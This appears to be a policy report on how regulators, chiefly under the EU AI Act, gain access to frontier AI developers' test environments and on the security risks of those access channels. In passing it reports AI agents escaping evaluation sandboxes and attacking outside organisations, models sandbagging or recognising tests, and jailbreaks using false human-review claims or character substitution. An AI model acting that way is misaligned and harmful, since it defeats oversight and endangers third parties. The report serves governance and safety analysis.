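# Regulator access to AI developers' testing environments and the security risks of the access channels

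## What a regulator asks to see, and how the access can be abused

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Before releasing them, the companies that build them test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Until recently, outsiders mostly knew only what the companies chose to publish about those tests. Regulators have begun to ask for more. The European Commission can now order a developer to give it access to a model, government institutes in the United States and Britain test unreleased models by agreement, and some American states have turned to outside auditors. They are interested in the developer's *evaluation infrastructure*, which consists of the isolated test environments, the test programs, the model versions with and without safeguards, the logs, and the computers that run them.

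An outsider reaches this infrastructure through an *access channel*, which may be an account, a connection, a device, a file transfer or a person. Someone else can also use any of these channels. A thief with an inspector's password can question an unreleased model through the inspector's account, and a network link into a test environment can also carry data out. Most disputes about regulator access are about who should bear that risk and who decides when it is too high.

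### One test run

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to test whether it can break into a company's network without human help. This example shows where the things a regulator might want to see are kept.

The testers first choose which version of the model to test. The version that customers will use refuses many requests, and smaller programs called classifiers block dangerous inputs and outputs. A refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got round those safeguards, so the testers also run a "helpful-only" version that complies with nearly everything. For the same reason, developers give American government testers versions with reduced guardrails, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. A regulator who knows which version was tested can tell whether the developer measured the model's full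 capabilities and whether the public will get the same model or a later one.

A regulator also asks to see the test program, which includes the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the code that scores them. A model with one attempt and no way to run its own code will look weaker than the same model with fifty attempts and a command line. Without the program, a regulator cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call the dangerous outcome a false negative, in which a capability exists but nobody detects it, and they expect wider access to make this rarer.

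The run takes place in a sandbox, an isolated group of virtual machines that hold the practice targets. The isolation is seldom total, because the model usually runs on other computers and has to exchange messages with the sandbox, and a hacking test may need to fetch software. The sandbox is closed only if a few network rules are set correctly, which a regulator could check on the system itself but hardly from a written report.

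The logs record everything the model does, including prompts, commands, results, and often the chain of thought, which is the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts. A regulator can use the logs to find out why a model failed. Charnock and colleagues point out that the chain of thought helps distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refused it or underperformed. The logs also contain a full record of any attack that worked.

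Finally, a regulator asks to speak to staff. The engineers know which runs they discarded and why, and the managers know what result would have stopped the release. These requests are not unusual. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed documentation, data, code and models as things evaluators may need, along with the software to run a model in its working environment and information on how the company makes decisions.

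### Depth of access, and custody

Access is usually graded by how much of the model an outsider can see. With *black-box access*, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model judged each possible next word to be. *White-box access* gives the evaluator all of the internals, including the activations (the values the network computes as it handles a prompt) and the gradients (how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly), and allows them to fine-tune the model, or train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, data, code and the findings of internal tests.

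Charnock and colleagues classify access by its depth, the information provided about the model, and the time allowed. In their survey, time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues use the three dimensions to define three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. They propose matching these levels to the phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

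A regulator can have deep access to a model without *custody*, meaning control of the machines that hold the weights, code and logs. Under what researchers call structured access, the evaluator runs grey-box or white-box tools through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's computers. If the developer instead sends a copy of the model to a government laboratory, there are two sites to defend, and a thief will target the weaker one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests as a rule of thumb that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. Whether anyone could do so unnoticed depends largely on who has custody.

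### What can go wrong

**Theft of the weights.** Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run and alter the model without the developer's monitoring. The research organisation RAND (2024) published the study that most later work on this danger builds on. RAND gives priority to protecting weights because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model took only its architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights, and computing power at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). Those prices are two years old, but the argument does not depend on them. It helps defenders that frontier weights fill terabytes, so a company can watch for copying on that scale, and that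 most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the weights directly.

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. It listed an attack if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several testified to cases that had never become public. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises the results in *Securing AI Model Weights*: 38 attack vectors, a scale of attackers from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a sample set of defences. RAND deliberately left out tampering, the misuse of legitimate interfaces, and the secrecy of source code and architecture. A high security level is therefore evidence that the weights are hard to steal, but it is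 not much evidence of what an attacker could do with an inspector's account.

RAND has since filled part of the gap with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same framework to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels". Insights are scattered over code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and an outsider can pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An inspector who works in a locked room and copies nothing will still remember whatever they understood. The framework's main remedy is compartmentalisation, under which few people see a complete insight. That is hard to reconcile with an inspector's task of learning how the whole system fits together.

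**Leakage of hazardous results.** A successful test may produce a working exploit, or a phrase that switches the safeguards off. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) gives a mild example from Anthropic's work with American government testers, in which a false claim that a human had already reviewed a request, or a simple substitution of characters, could get past the model's safety mechanisms. Anthropic fixed the flaws, but until a developer does so, anyone who obtains the test report can use it as instructions. Model weights are partly protected by their size, but a test report is small enough to email.

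An attacker who finds the developer too well defended can try to steal an inspector's credentials from the regulator instead. RAND sorted 38 attack vectors into nine categories, one of which is compromised credentials, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which came out of a meeting of about 40 experts at the British security think tank, describes a matrix of access and risk that also includes them. Charnock and colleagues list standard defences that are well tried in other industries: temporary accounts that disable themselves, permissions that cover only what the evaluator's role requires, and a ban on wireless connections for devices the company does not own.

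None of those measures does much against an evaluator who holds the right credentials and abuses them. Charnock and colleagues imagine one who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. A more ordinary problem is an evaluator who reviews several companies and, without malice, carries what he learned at one into the next. Testing organizations and developers also hire from the same small pool of people. The White House removed a newly appointed head of the American testing office, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to the company.

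Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an evaluator who can fine-tune the model, or an intruder in the evaluator's account, could plant a behaviour in the copy under test. The behaviour could then end up in the product if the developer later used that copy. A developer can largely prevent this by giving the evaluator a separate copy and destroying it after the tests. This takes few resources compared with the other precautions, but it leaves the developer with one more copy to guard until then.

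When an inspector's queries run on the developer's machines, the developer can read them, work out what worries the regulator, and train the model to do well on those exact questions without changing its underlying ability. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and what they did. These protect against a rogue inspector, but a rogue developer could also use them to learn what was tested. A model can also spoil a test without the developer intending it. RUSI's participants worried about "evaluation awareness", in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently, and thought that evaluators may need access to raw chains of thought and the model's internal representations to deal with it.

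An AI agent under test could use an inspector's live connection to get out of the sandbox. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, and a hacking test gives it both the tools and the instruction to attack. OpenAI attributed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to an agent in one of its internal evaluations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A live link for an inspector adds another exception to the sandbox's network rules, and the inspector's own computer may be less well defended than the developer's.

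The table lists the main forms of access and what each one exposes. The ratings are rough judgements based on the mechanisms above; nobody has measured them.

| Form of access | Weights | Hazardous results | Design secrets | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, safeguards on | Low | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Black-box, safeguards off | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Grey-box | Low | As for black-box | Medium: log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture | Low |
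| White-box, developer keeps custody | Medium: depends on the interface | High | High | High if evaluators can fine-tune a shared copy |
| White-box, regulator holds a copy | High | High | High | Confined to that copy |
| Documents, logs and interviews | Low | High: logs contain the attacks that worked | High | Low |

The depth of access is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its abuse could do. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access offers strong security guarantees, which seems right for protecting the model's weights. But they also count queries to helpful-only models as black-box access, and a stolen account for such a model would do the public more harm than one with grey-box access to a model with its safeguards on.

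### Who can demand access today

The European Commission can compel access by binding decision, under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute depend on developers' consent. CAISI, a Commerce Department office with fewer than 200 staff, announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Next Web notes, however, that CAISI has no subpoena power and cannot block a release, and that the companies may withdraw whenever they like. Illinois instead requires third-party audits under SB 315, which the frontier-AI laws of California and New York do not, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, also rely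 on outside auditors, while Virginia has only told its officials to study the idea.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make auditing a federal duty. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would undergo a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization", which could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. Developers that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary does not specify whether the verifier could run its own tests on the model.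 The verifier could subcontract specialised parts of the work, which would give more people access to unredacted material.

The bill has not become law, and its terms are still changing. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but that the full text had not appeared ten days later. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that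 Democrats will then hold the majority in both the House and Senate. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

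## Access first, legal challenge afterwards

Under an access-first procedure, the regulator orders access and the developer must comply by the deadline, even if it believes the order is unlawful. The developer can ask a court to annul the order, but the inspectors will usually finish before the court rules. The European Union has chosen this procedure for AI models. It has long inspected suspected cartels in a similar way, and the United States applies a stricter version to medicine factories.

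The main argument for granting access before a legal challenge is that the inspected company controls the evidence. A developer can change a sandbox's network rules in minutes, delete a helpful-only version of a model after a test and let old logs expire. If it has three months' warning, the inspectors will see the sandbox after three months of repairs. This can happen even at an honest company, because any good engineer who finds a faulty rule will fix it, but the regulator wants to know what the model could reach before the fix.

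A developer that could withhold access until judgment might also keep the regulator away from a model for as long as anyone was using it, even if the developer eventually lost in court. EU courts often take years to decide a case, while AI companies replace their leading models within months.

A company that chooses what outsiders see can affect what they find. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an independent evaluation group, warned in 2025 that its tests of o3 could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance, and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

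Relying on companies to report their own problems leaves gaps even when the companies are honest. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that her staff had learned from the press about some cases of AI agents escaping from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

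A developer may object that giving the regulator access is dangerous. Supporters of access-first can reply that a regulator cannot judge this claim without examining the system, and that the company has its own reasons for making it. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, discusses a similar dispute over a Commission order that makes Google open Android to rival AI assistants. Bologa wants regulators to test a company's security objections in a way that could prove them right or wrong. Under an access-first procedure, the regulator tests objections to its own request.

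### The European procedure, step by step

The Commission normally starts by asking for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider (a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) to hand over its compliance documents and any further information needed to check that it obeys the law. According to Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

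If the answers are not enough to check compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. A formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists is the most likely trigger for such an investigation. The European Commission's *Article 92* makes insufficient answers a condition only for compliance checks, so in a systemic-risk case the AI Office could evaluate the model without requesting answers first.

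Under Article 92(7), the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures before requesting access. The provider could use this dialogue to explain which access channel it considers safe, but it has no right to a dialogue.

The Commission then adopts an access decision. Under Article 2(1) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It may also set minimum speeds and capacities, so that a provider cannot meet its obligation with a connection too slow for testing. Article 2(4) requires the provider to give access to every element of the model that the evaluation needs, without undue delay and within the time limit.

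The Implementing Regulation sets no minimum period for this. A provider can ask for more time under Article 13 if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. A developer with an urgent security problem would probably have to raise it through such a request, and the Commission, which is also the body seeking access, would decide whether the problem was real.

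A provider that fails to give access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and let the provider see its file if asked. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, and that period is paused while a court case about its decision is pending, so a developer cannot avoid the fine by prolonging litigation.

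But neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation allows Commission officials to enter a developer's premises or seize a server. Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to inspect premises and interview people, but that power covers AI systems, which are products built on models. The AI Office also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, so it might be able to interview some of the people who work on the model by investigating a chatbot built on it.

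A rich developer might therefore decide to refuse and pay. The usual answer is a periodic penalty, which grows for as long as the company keeps refusing. Uuk points out that the AI Act and the draft Implementing Regulation both mention such penalties without specifying when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. The final text does not specify this either. The Commission's stronger threat is probably Article 5(3), which lets it keep a model off the EU market before opening proceedings. To do so, it must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A refusal of access might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still have to show the risk.

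### What an access decision can cover

The AI Act itself mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2(2) of the Implementing Regulation is much more concrete. The Commission may ask for:

- access through APIs;
- internal access, up to and beyond every level of access that the provider gives its own employees;
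- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the evaluator interacts with it.

The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, and the provider may not attach technical or other constraints that materially impede it.

This list does not specify whether "access to model weights" means that evaluators run their tools on the developer's machines or that the developer sends the Commission a copy, which would create another site to defend. The Commission can settle this in the conditions of each decision, but the Implementing Regulation contains no instruction to prefer the safer arrangement.

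The list in Article 2(2) also focuses on the model, but much of what a regulator wants to see is outside the model. The list does not name the sandbox, the scoring code or the logs of past tests. Employee-level access would often include them, and the Commission can request logs as information under Article 91. Still, a developer could argue that a test environment is not part of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The list also does not name helpful-only versions, although Uuk had asked the Commission to state that its powers cover models both with and without their safeguards.

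Article 14(4) covers information that a provider shares in real time or nearly so, through an API or an equivalent connection. The Commission defines the method and the duration. A continuous feed would make it harder for a provider to tidy up before an inspection, but it would also give an attacker weeks or months to find the connection, whereas a single file transfer ends within hours. Before setting the method, the Commission may invite the provider to propose others, which could include a safer channel, but it need not do so or accept the proposal.

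Developers gained a little between the draft of March 2026 and the final text of July. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft gave them at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, compared with 21 now. The draft also let the Commission make them "disable and remove" logging of its access, while the final text only lets it make them disable the logging. The draft required developers to give access in a timely and effective manner, which is vaguer than the current requirement to meet a fixed time limit. Digital Watch's summary of the draft does not mention the invitation to propose other methods of real-time sharing, so that may also be new.

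The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the broad powers in the draft. Uuk, its head of European policy, argued that evaluators cannot find some systemic risks through an API alone, and that an explicit list of what the Commission can demand would make long legal battles less likely. He also backed interim measures, because a fault in one model can quickly reach the many businesses that build on it. He wanted the Commission to be able to order these measures both before and after proceedings open, but the final text still provides for them only before.

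Uuk's hope of avoiding legal battles may be too optimistic. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but cannot extend it. If a court decided that a copy of the weights went beyond "appropriate technical means and tools", the list in Article 2(2) would not make the order lawful.

### Asking a court to stop it

A developer can challenge an access decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It has two months from notification, plus a ten-day extension for distance, to ask the General Court to annul the decision. It could argue that the Commission exceeded its powers, gave inadequate reasons or demanded more than the evaluation needed. Under Article 278, however, the action does not suspend the decision. Bologa describes a current example from another field, in which Google has appealed against the Android order but its draft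 terms for rivals are still due on 1 February 2027.

To have the decision suspended before judgment, the developer must also apply for interim relief under Articles 278 and 279. The president of the General Court considers whether the main case is arguable, whether the developer would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and whether its interest in suspension outweighs the interest in enforcing the decision immediately. In very urgent cases, the president can suspend the decision provisionally before the Commission has replied. This gives a developer with a short deadline some protection, but it can apply only if it has brought the main action, so its lawyers must prepare both filings within days or weeks.

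The test of irreparable harm fits AI security badly, because applicants must show harm to themselves. If a thief stole a dangerous model through an inspector's connection, the worst damage might fall on hospitals or banks outside the case, and the judge would consider that damage only when balancing the interests. The developer would also have to show that the harm was sufficiently probable, and a general worry about the regulator's computers would hardly be enough.

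The court's usual reason for refusing to suspend an inspection dates from 1987, when the German chemicals company Hoechst turned Commission inspectors away and asked for a suspension. The president of the Court of Justice refused, reasoning that if Hoechst later won, the Commission would be unable to use the documents it had taken. This makes sense in a cartel case, where the company mainly fears that the documents will lead to a fine. It does not help a developer whose attack code or training methods have leaked, because ordering the Commission to ignore a document does not recover it from whoever stole it.

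Keeping the data abroad may not help a developer either. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, objected to handing over mailboxes held on servers in China during an inspection of its European offices. In 2024 the president of the General Court refused to suspend the inspection. American developers could raise a similar objection about test systems in the United States. But inspectors could enter Nuctech's offices, whereas under the AI Act the Commission can only order access and fine developers that refuse.

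### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission says that the AI Office collected information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Implementing Regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The first formal requests for information followed two weeks later. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on 26 August. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside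 evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release.

Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work. A larger group received questions about copyright. In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

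The requests were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes. In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, and according to Mondaq, the same rule applies to AI systems. Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to answer, but the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not, according to Euractiv.

The Commission then turned to the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's (2026) *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The European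 Commission's *AI scientific panel* reports that the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October on the loss of control of models.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports.

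The Commission has not announced an access decision. In December it was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It is therefore not publicly known how long a deadline the Commission would set, whether it would ask for model weights, or what connection it would use.

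The first months also show that the procedure gives companies plenty of warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have known since July that the Commission was interested in their test environments, and the Commission has asked them what they have changed. Evaluators who arrived in early 2027 would see the repaired environments. They could still learn a good deal from old logs, if the companies had kept them.

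A shortage of staff may partly explain the slow pace, since the AI Office gains little from ordering white-box access until it can run a white-box evaluation. Before enforcement began, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has since added 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

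### Models still in testing

The companies may also argue that the AI Act does not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to Constantin, lawyers say this exclusion puts the tests beyond the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the resulting uncertainty over whether the Act covers a model that escapes its test environment.

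A Commission official offered a compromise, quoted in Italian in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This matches the common-sense view that an attack on outsiders is no longer just a test. But under the Act's definition, placing a model on the market involves supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to anyone when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

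The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing as well as selling them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some duties begin during development, since a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The companies could answer that the duties in Article 55 apply to each model separately and do not yet apply to an unreleased one.

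On the official's reading, the Commission could not order access to an unreleased model's sandbox until the model had escaped from it. It could still evaluate models already on sale and use employee-level access to look at the environments where the developer continues to test them. But to find a faulty network rule before an accident, it would need the broader reading to prevail or the developer to consent.

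### Competition inspections

The EU's cartel inspections come much closer to the ideal of an inspection without warning. Under Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, Commission officials can enter business premises, examine records in any form, take copies, seal rooms and ask staff to explain facts or documents. A company must submit to an inspection that the Commission has ordered by decision. If the company resists, the member state must help the officials, with the police if necessary. National law may require a judge's permission for the use of force, but the judge checks only that the decision is authentic and that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. Only the EU courts can rule whether the inspection itself is lawful.

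A company that obstructs an inspection can be fined up to 1 percent of its turnover, and one that refuses to submit also faces a daily penalty until it complies. The energy company E.ON paid €38 million after inspectors found a broken seal on a door. The Commission has similar powers when it investigates foreign subsidies, and it has provisionally accused the online marketplace Temu of failing to cooperate with an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

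Commission inspectors arrived without warning at Nexans, a French cable maker, in January 2009 with a decision that covered electric cables in general. In November 2012, almost four years later, the General Court annulled part of the decision because the Commission had had reasonable grounds to suspect a cartel only in high-voltage underwater and underground cables. It should not have searched for evidence about other kinds.

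Under the rule from Hoechst, the Commission could not use what it had collected under the annulled part, but it kept the material on high-voltage cables. In 2014 it found that Nexans and ten other producers had taken part in a cartel, and it imposed fines totalling about €302 million, including one on Nexans. The remedy worked for a company worried about fines, but it could not undo the fact that the inspectors had already read the documents.

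Nexans also complained that the inspectors had copied data from its computers and taken it to Brussels to continue the search there. The Court of Justice accepted this in 2020, provided that the company keeps the safeguards it would have had in a search on its own premises. In cartel cases, officials take sales emails and price lists, which lose most of their value within a few years, whereas a copy of a frontier model would be worth stealing as soon as it reached the regulator.

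### Medicine factories

American law goes further and makes refusal a crime. Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspector who shows credentials and a written notice to enter a factory at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits. In plants that make prescription medicines, the inspection can cover records, processes and controls. Section 301(f) prohibits refusing entry or inspection, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison.

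In 2012 Congress added a commercial penalty. If a factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the law treats its medicines as adulterated, and the company can no longer sell them legally in the United States. This matters most for foreign factories, because American prosecutors cannot easily reach their managers but the FDA can stop their products at the border. The Commission has comparable leverage over an American AI developer only if it can keep the company's model off the European market.

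The FDA has usually inspected American factories unannounced and given foreign ones weeks to prepare. In 2014 it began short-notice and unannounced inspections in India, and Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections there that ended in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60 percent. Surprise may not explain the whole increase, since the FDA could also have sent stricter inspectors or chosen worse factories. The agency ended the experiment in 2015 but announced in 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

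| | EU evaluation of an AI model | EU competition inspection | US medicines inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually questions first, then a decision with a deadline | Usually none | Usually none for American factories |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, with police help if necessary | Yes |
| Penalty for refusal | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine of up to 1 percent of turnover, plus daily penalties | Prosecution, and a ban on selling the medicines |
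| What inspectors can take away | Depends on the decision; possibly the weights | Copies of documents and data | Records and samples |

Section 704 excludes financial data, prices and most research data from FDA inspections, and another part of the same Act makes it a crime for an official to reveal a trade secret learned during an inspection. Drug samples stolen from an FDA laboratory would be fairly harmless, because the thief would still need a factory to make more, but someone who stole an AI model's weights could run the model on rented computers.

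## Refusal first, independent review before access

Under a review-first procedure, a developer that considers an access order unlawful or dangerous can refuse it without penalty, and a neutral body decides whether the regulator gets access. American law has used this procedure for many ordinary inspections since 1967. The EU's rules for AI models do not use it, though some of the organisations that commented on those rules wanted parts of it.

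Supporters of independent review before access argue that a court can repair the harm from a wrongful refusal more easily than the harm from wrongful access. Annulling an access order does not recover model weights stolen in the meantime. A wrongful refusal usually does less lasting damage, provided the evidence survives, because the judge can order access and the evaluators then start late. Supporters would therefore rather risk a delay than a leak until the dispute is decided.

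They also object to regulators judging their own requests. Commission officials know what they want to test, but they may not know how the developer's network is set up, and they would bear little of the loss if their connection were insecure. A neutral reviewer could make them explain why they need a copy of the weights when their tools could run on the developer's machines. Officials who expect to have to explain this may also write narrower orders.

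This argument is strong only where a leak would be permanent and serious, as with model weights, helpful-only versions and logs of successful attacks. It doesn't justify delaying an evaluator who wants an ordinary account for a model already on sale. Delay can also cause permanent harm if the public is using a dangerous model during the dispute. The most defensible version would therefore limit the right of refusal to a few kinds of access and require the reviewer to decide within days.

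### What industry asked the Commission for

The Commission took comments on its draft Implementing Regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026. AI & Partners, a business association based in the Netherlands, came closest to asking for review before access. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing technology news site, the association complained on the first day that providers could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply. It based this complaint on Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court.

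Article 47 of the EU Charter probably does not require independent review before access. The Court of Justice held in a Luxembourg tax case in 2020 that a company must be able to challenge an order for information without first disobeying it and risking a fine, but an AI developer can already do that under Article 263 TFEU. In a 2015 case brought by the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Court also accepted that the Commission may inspect a company without a judge's prior permission if the courts can fully review the inspection afterwards. A developer could answer that later review is not an effective remedy for a stolen model. The Court has not ruled on an order for model weights, but the precedents favour the Commission.

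BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed requiring a "structured dialogue" between the Commission and the developer before every access decision, to work out how much access the evaluation needed (BSA, 2026). The AI Act leaves this dialogue to the AI Office's discretion. BSA also asked for an oral hearing and an independent procedural arbiter, as in competition cases, but it wanted these for disputes about the Commission's preliminary findings, which come when the Commission is considering a fine. By then the evaluators may have had access for months, and an arbiter could not undo a leak that had already happened.

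A compulsory dialogue might also help the Commission, as one of BSA's objections shows. Many developers run their models on cloud companies' computers, and their contracts may not allow them to give inspectors access. An order to open those computers could then fail even if the developer wanted to comply. BSA suggested that the Commission deal directly with the hosting company in such cases.

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a submission from another technology trade association, argued that model access should be a last resort. The Commission would first have to find documents and other information insufficient, and would then normally use an API before anything more intrusive. CCIA Europe also wanted providers to be able to object to outside experts, because a company may know about an expert's ties to a competitor or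 an old lawsuit that the Commission does not know about. It also disliked the idea of one expert evaluating several rivals.

The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose profession uses AI models in insurance and pensions, made a milder request. It strongly supported the regulation's aims and suggested only clarifying that the means of access would be necessary and proportionate (AAE, 2026).

BSA, CCIA Europe and AAE wanted narrower terms, an earlier conversation or both. None asked for a right to withhold access until a neutral body had ruled. Only the complaint from AI & Partners leads naturally to that right, since contesting the terms in advance achieves little if access goes ahead anyway. Narrower terms reduce what can leak under every order. A right of refusal would also let a developer withhold access when an order is narrow but unsafe, such as one for a single log file over a badly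 protected connection.

The final text gave the companies some of the narrower terms and none of the review:

| Request | Made by | Final Implementing Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A way to contest access terms before complying | AI & Partners | Not included |
| Compulsory dialogue before an access decision | BSA | Not included; dialogue remains optional |
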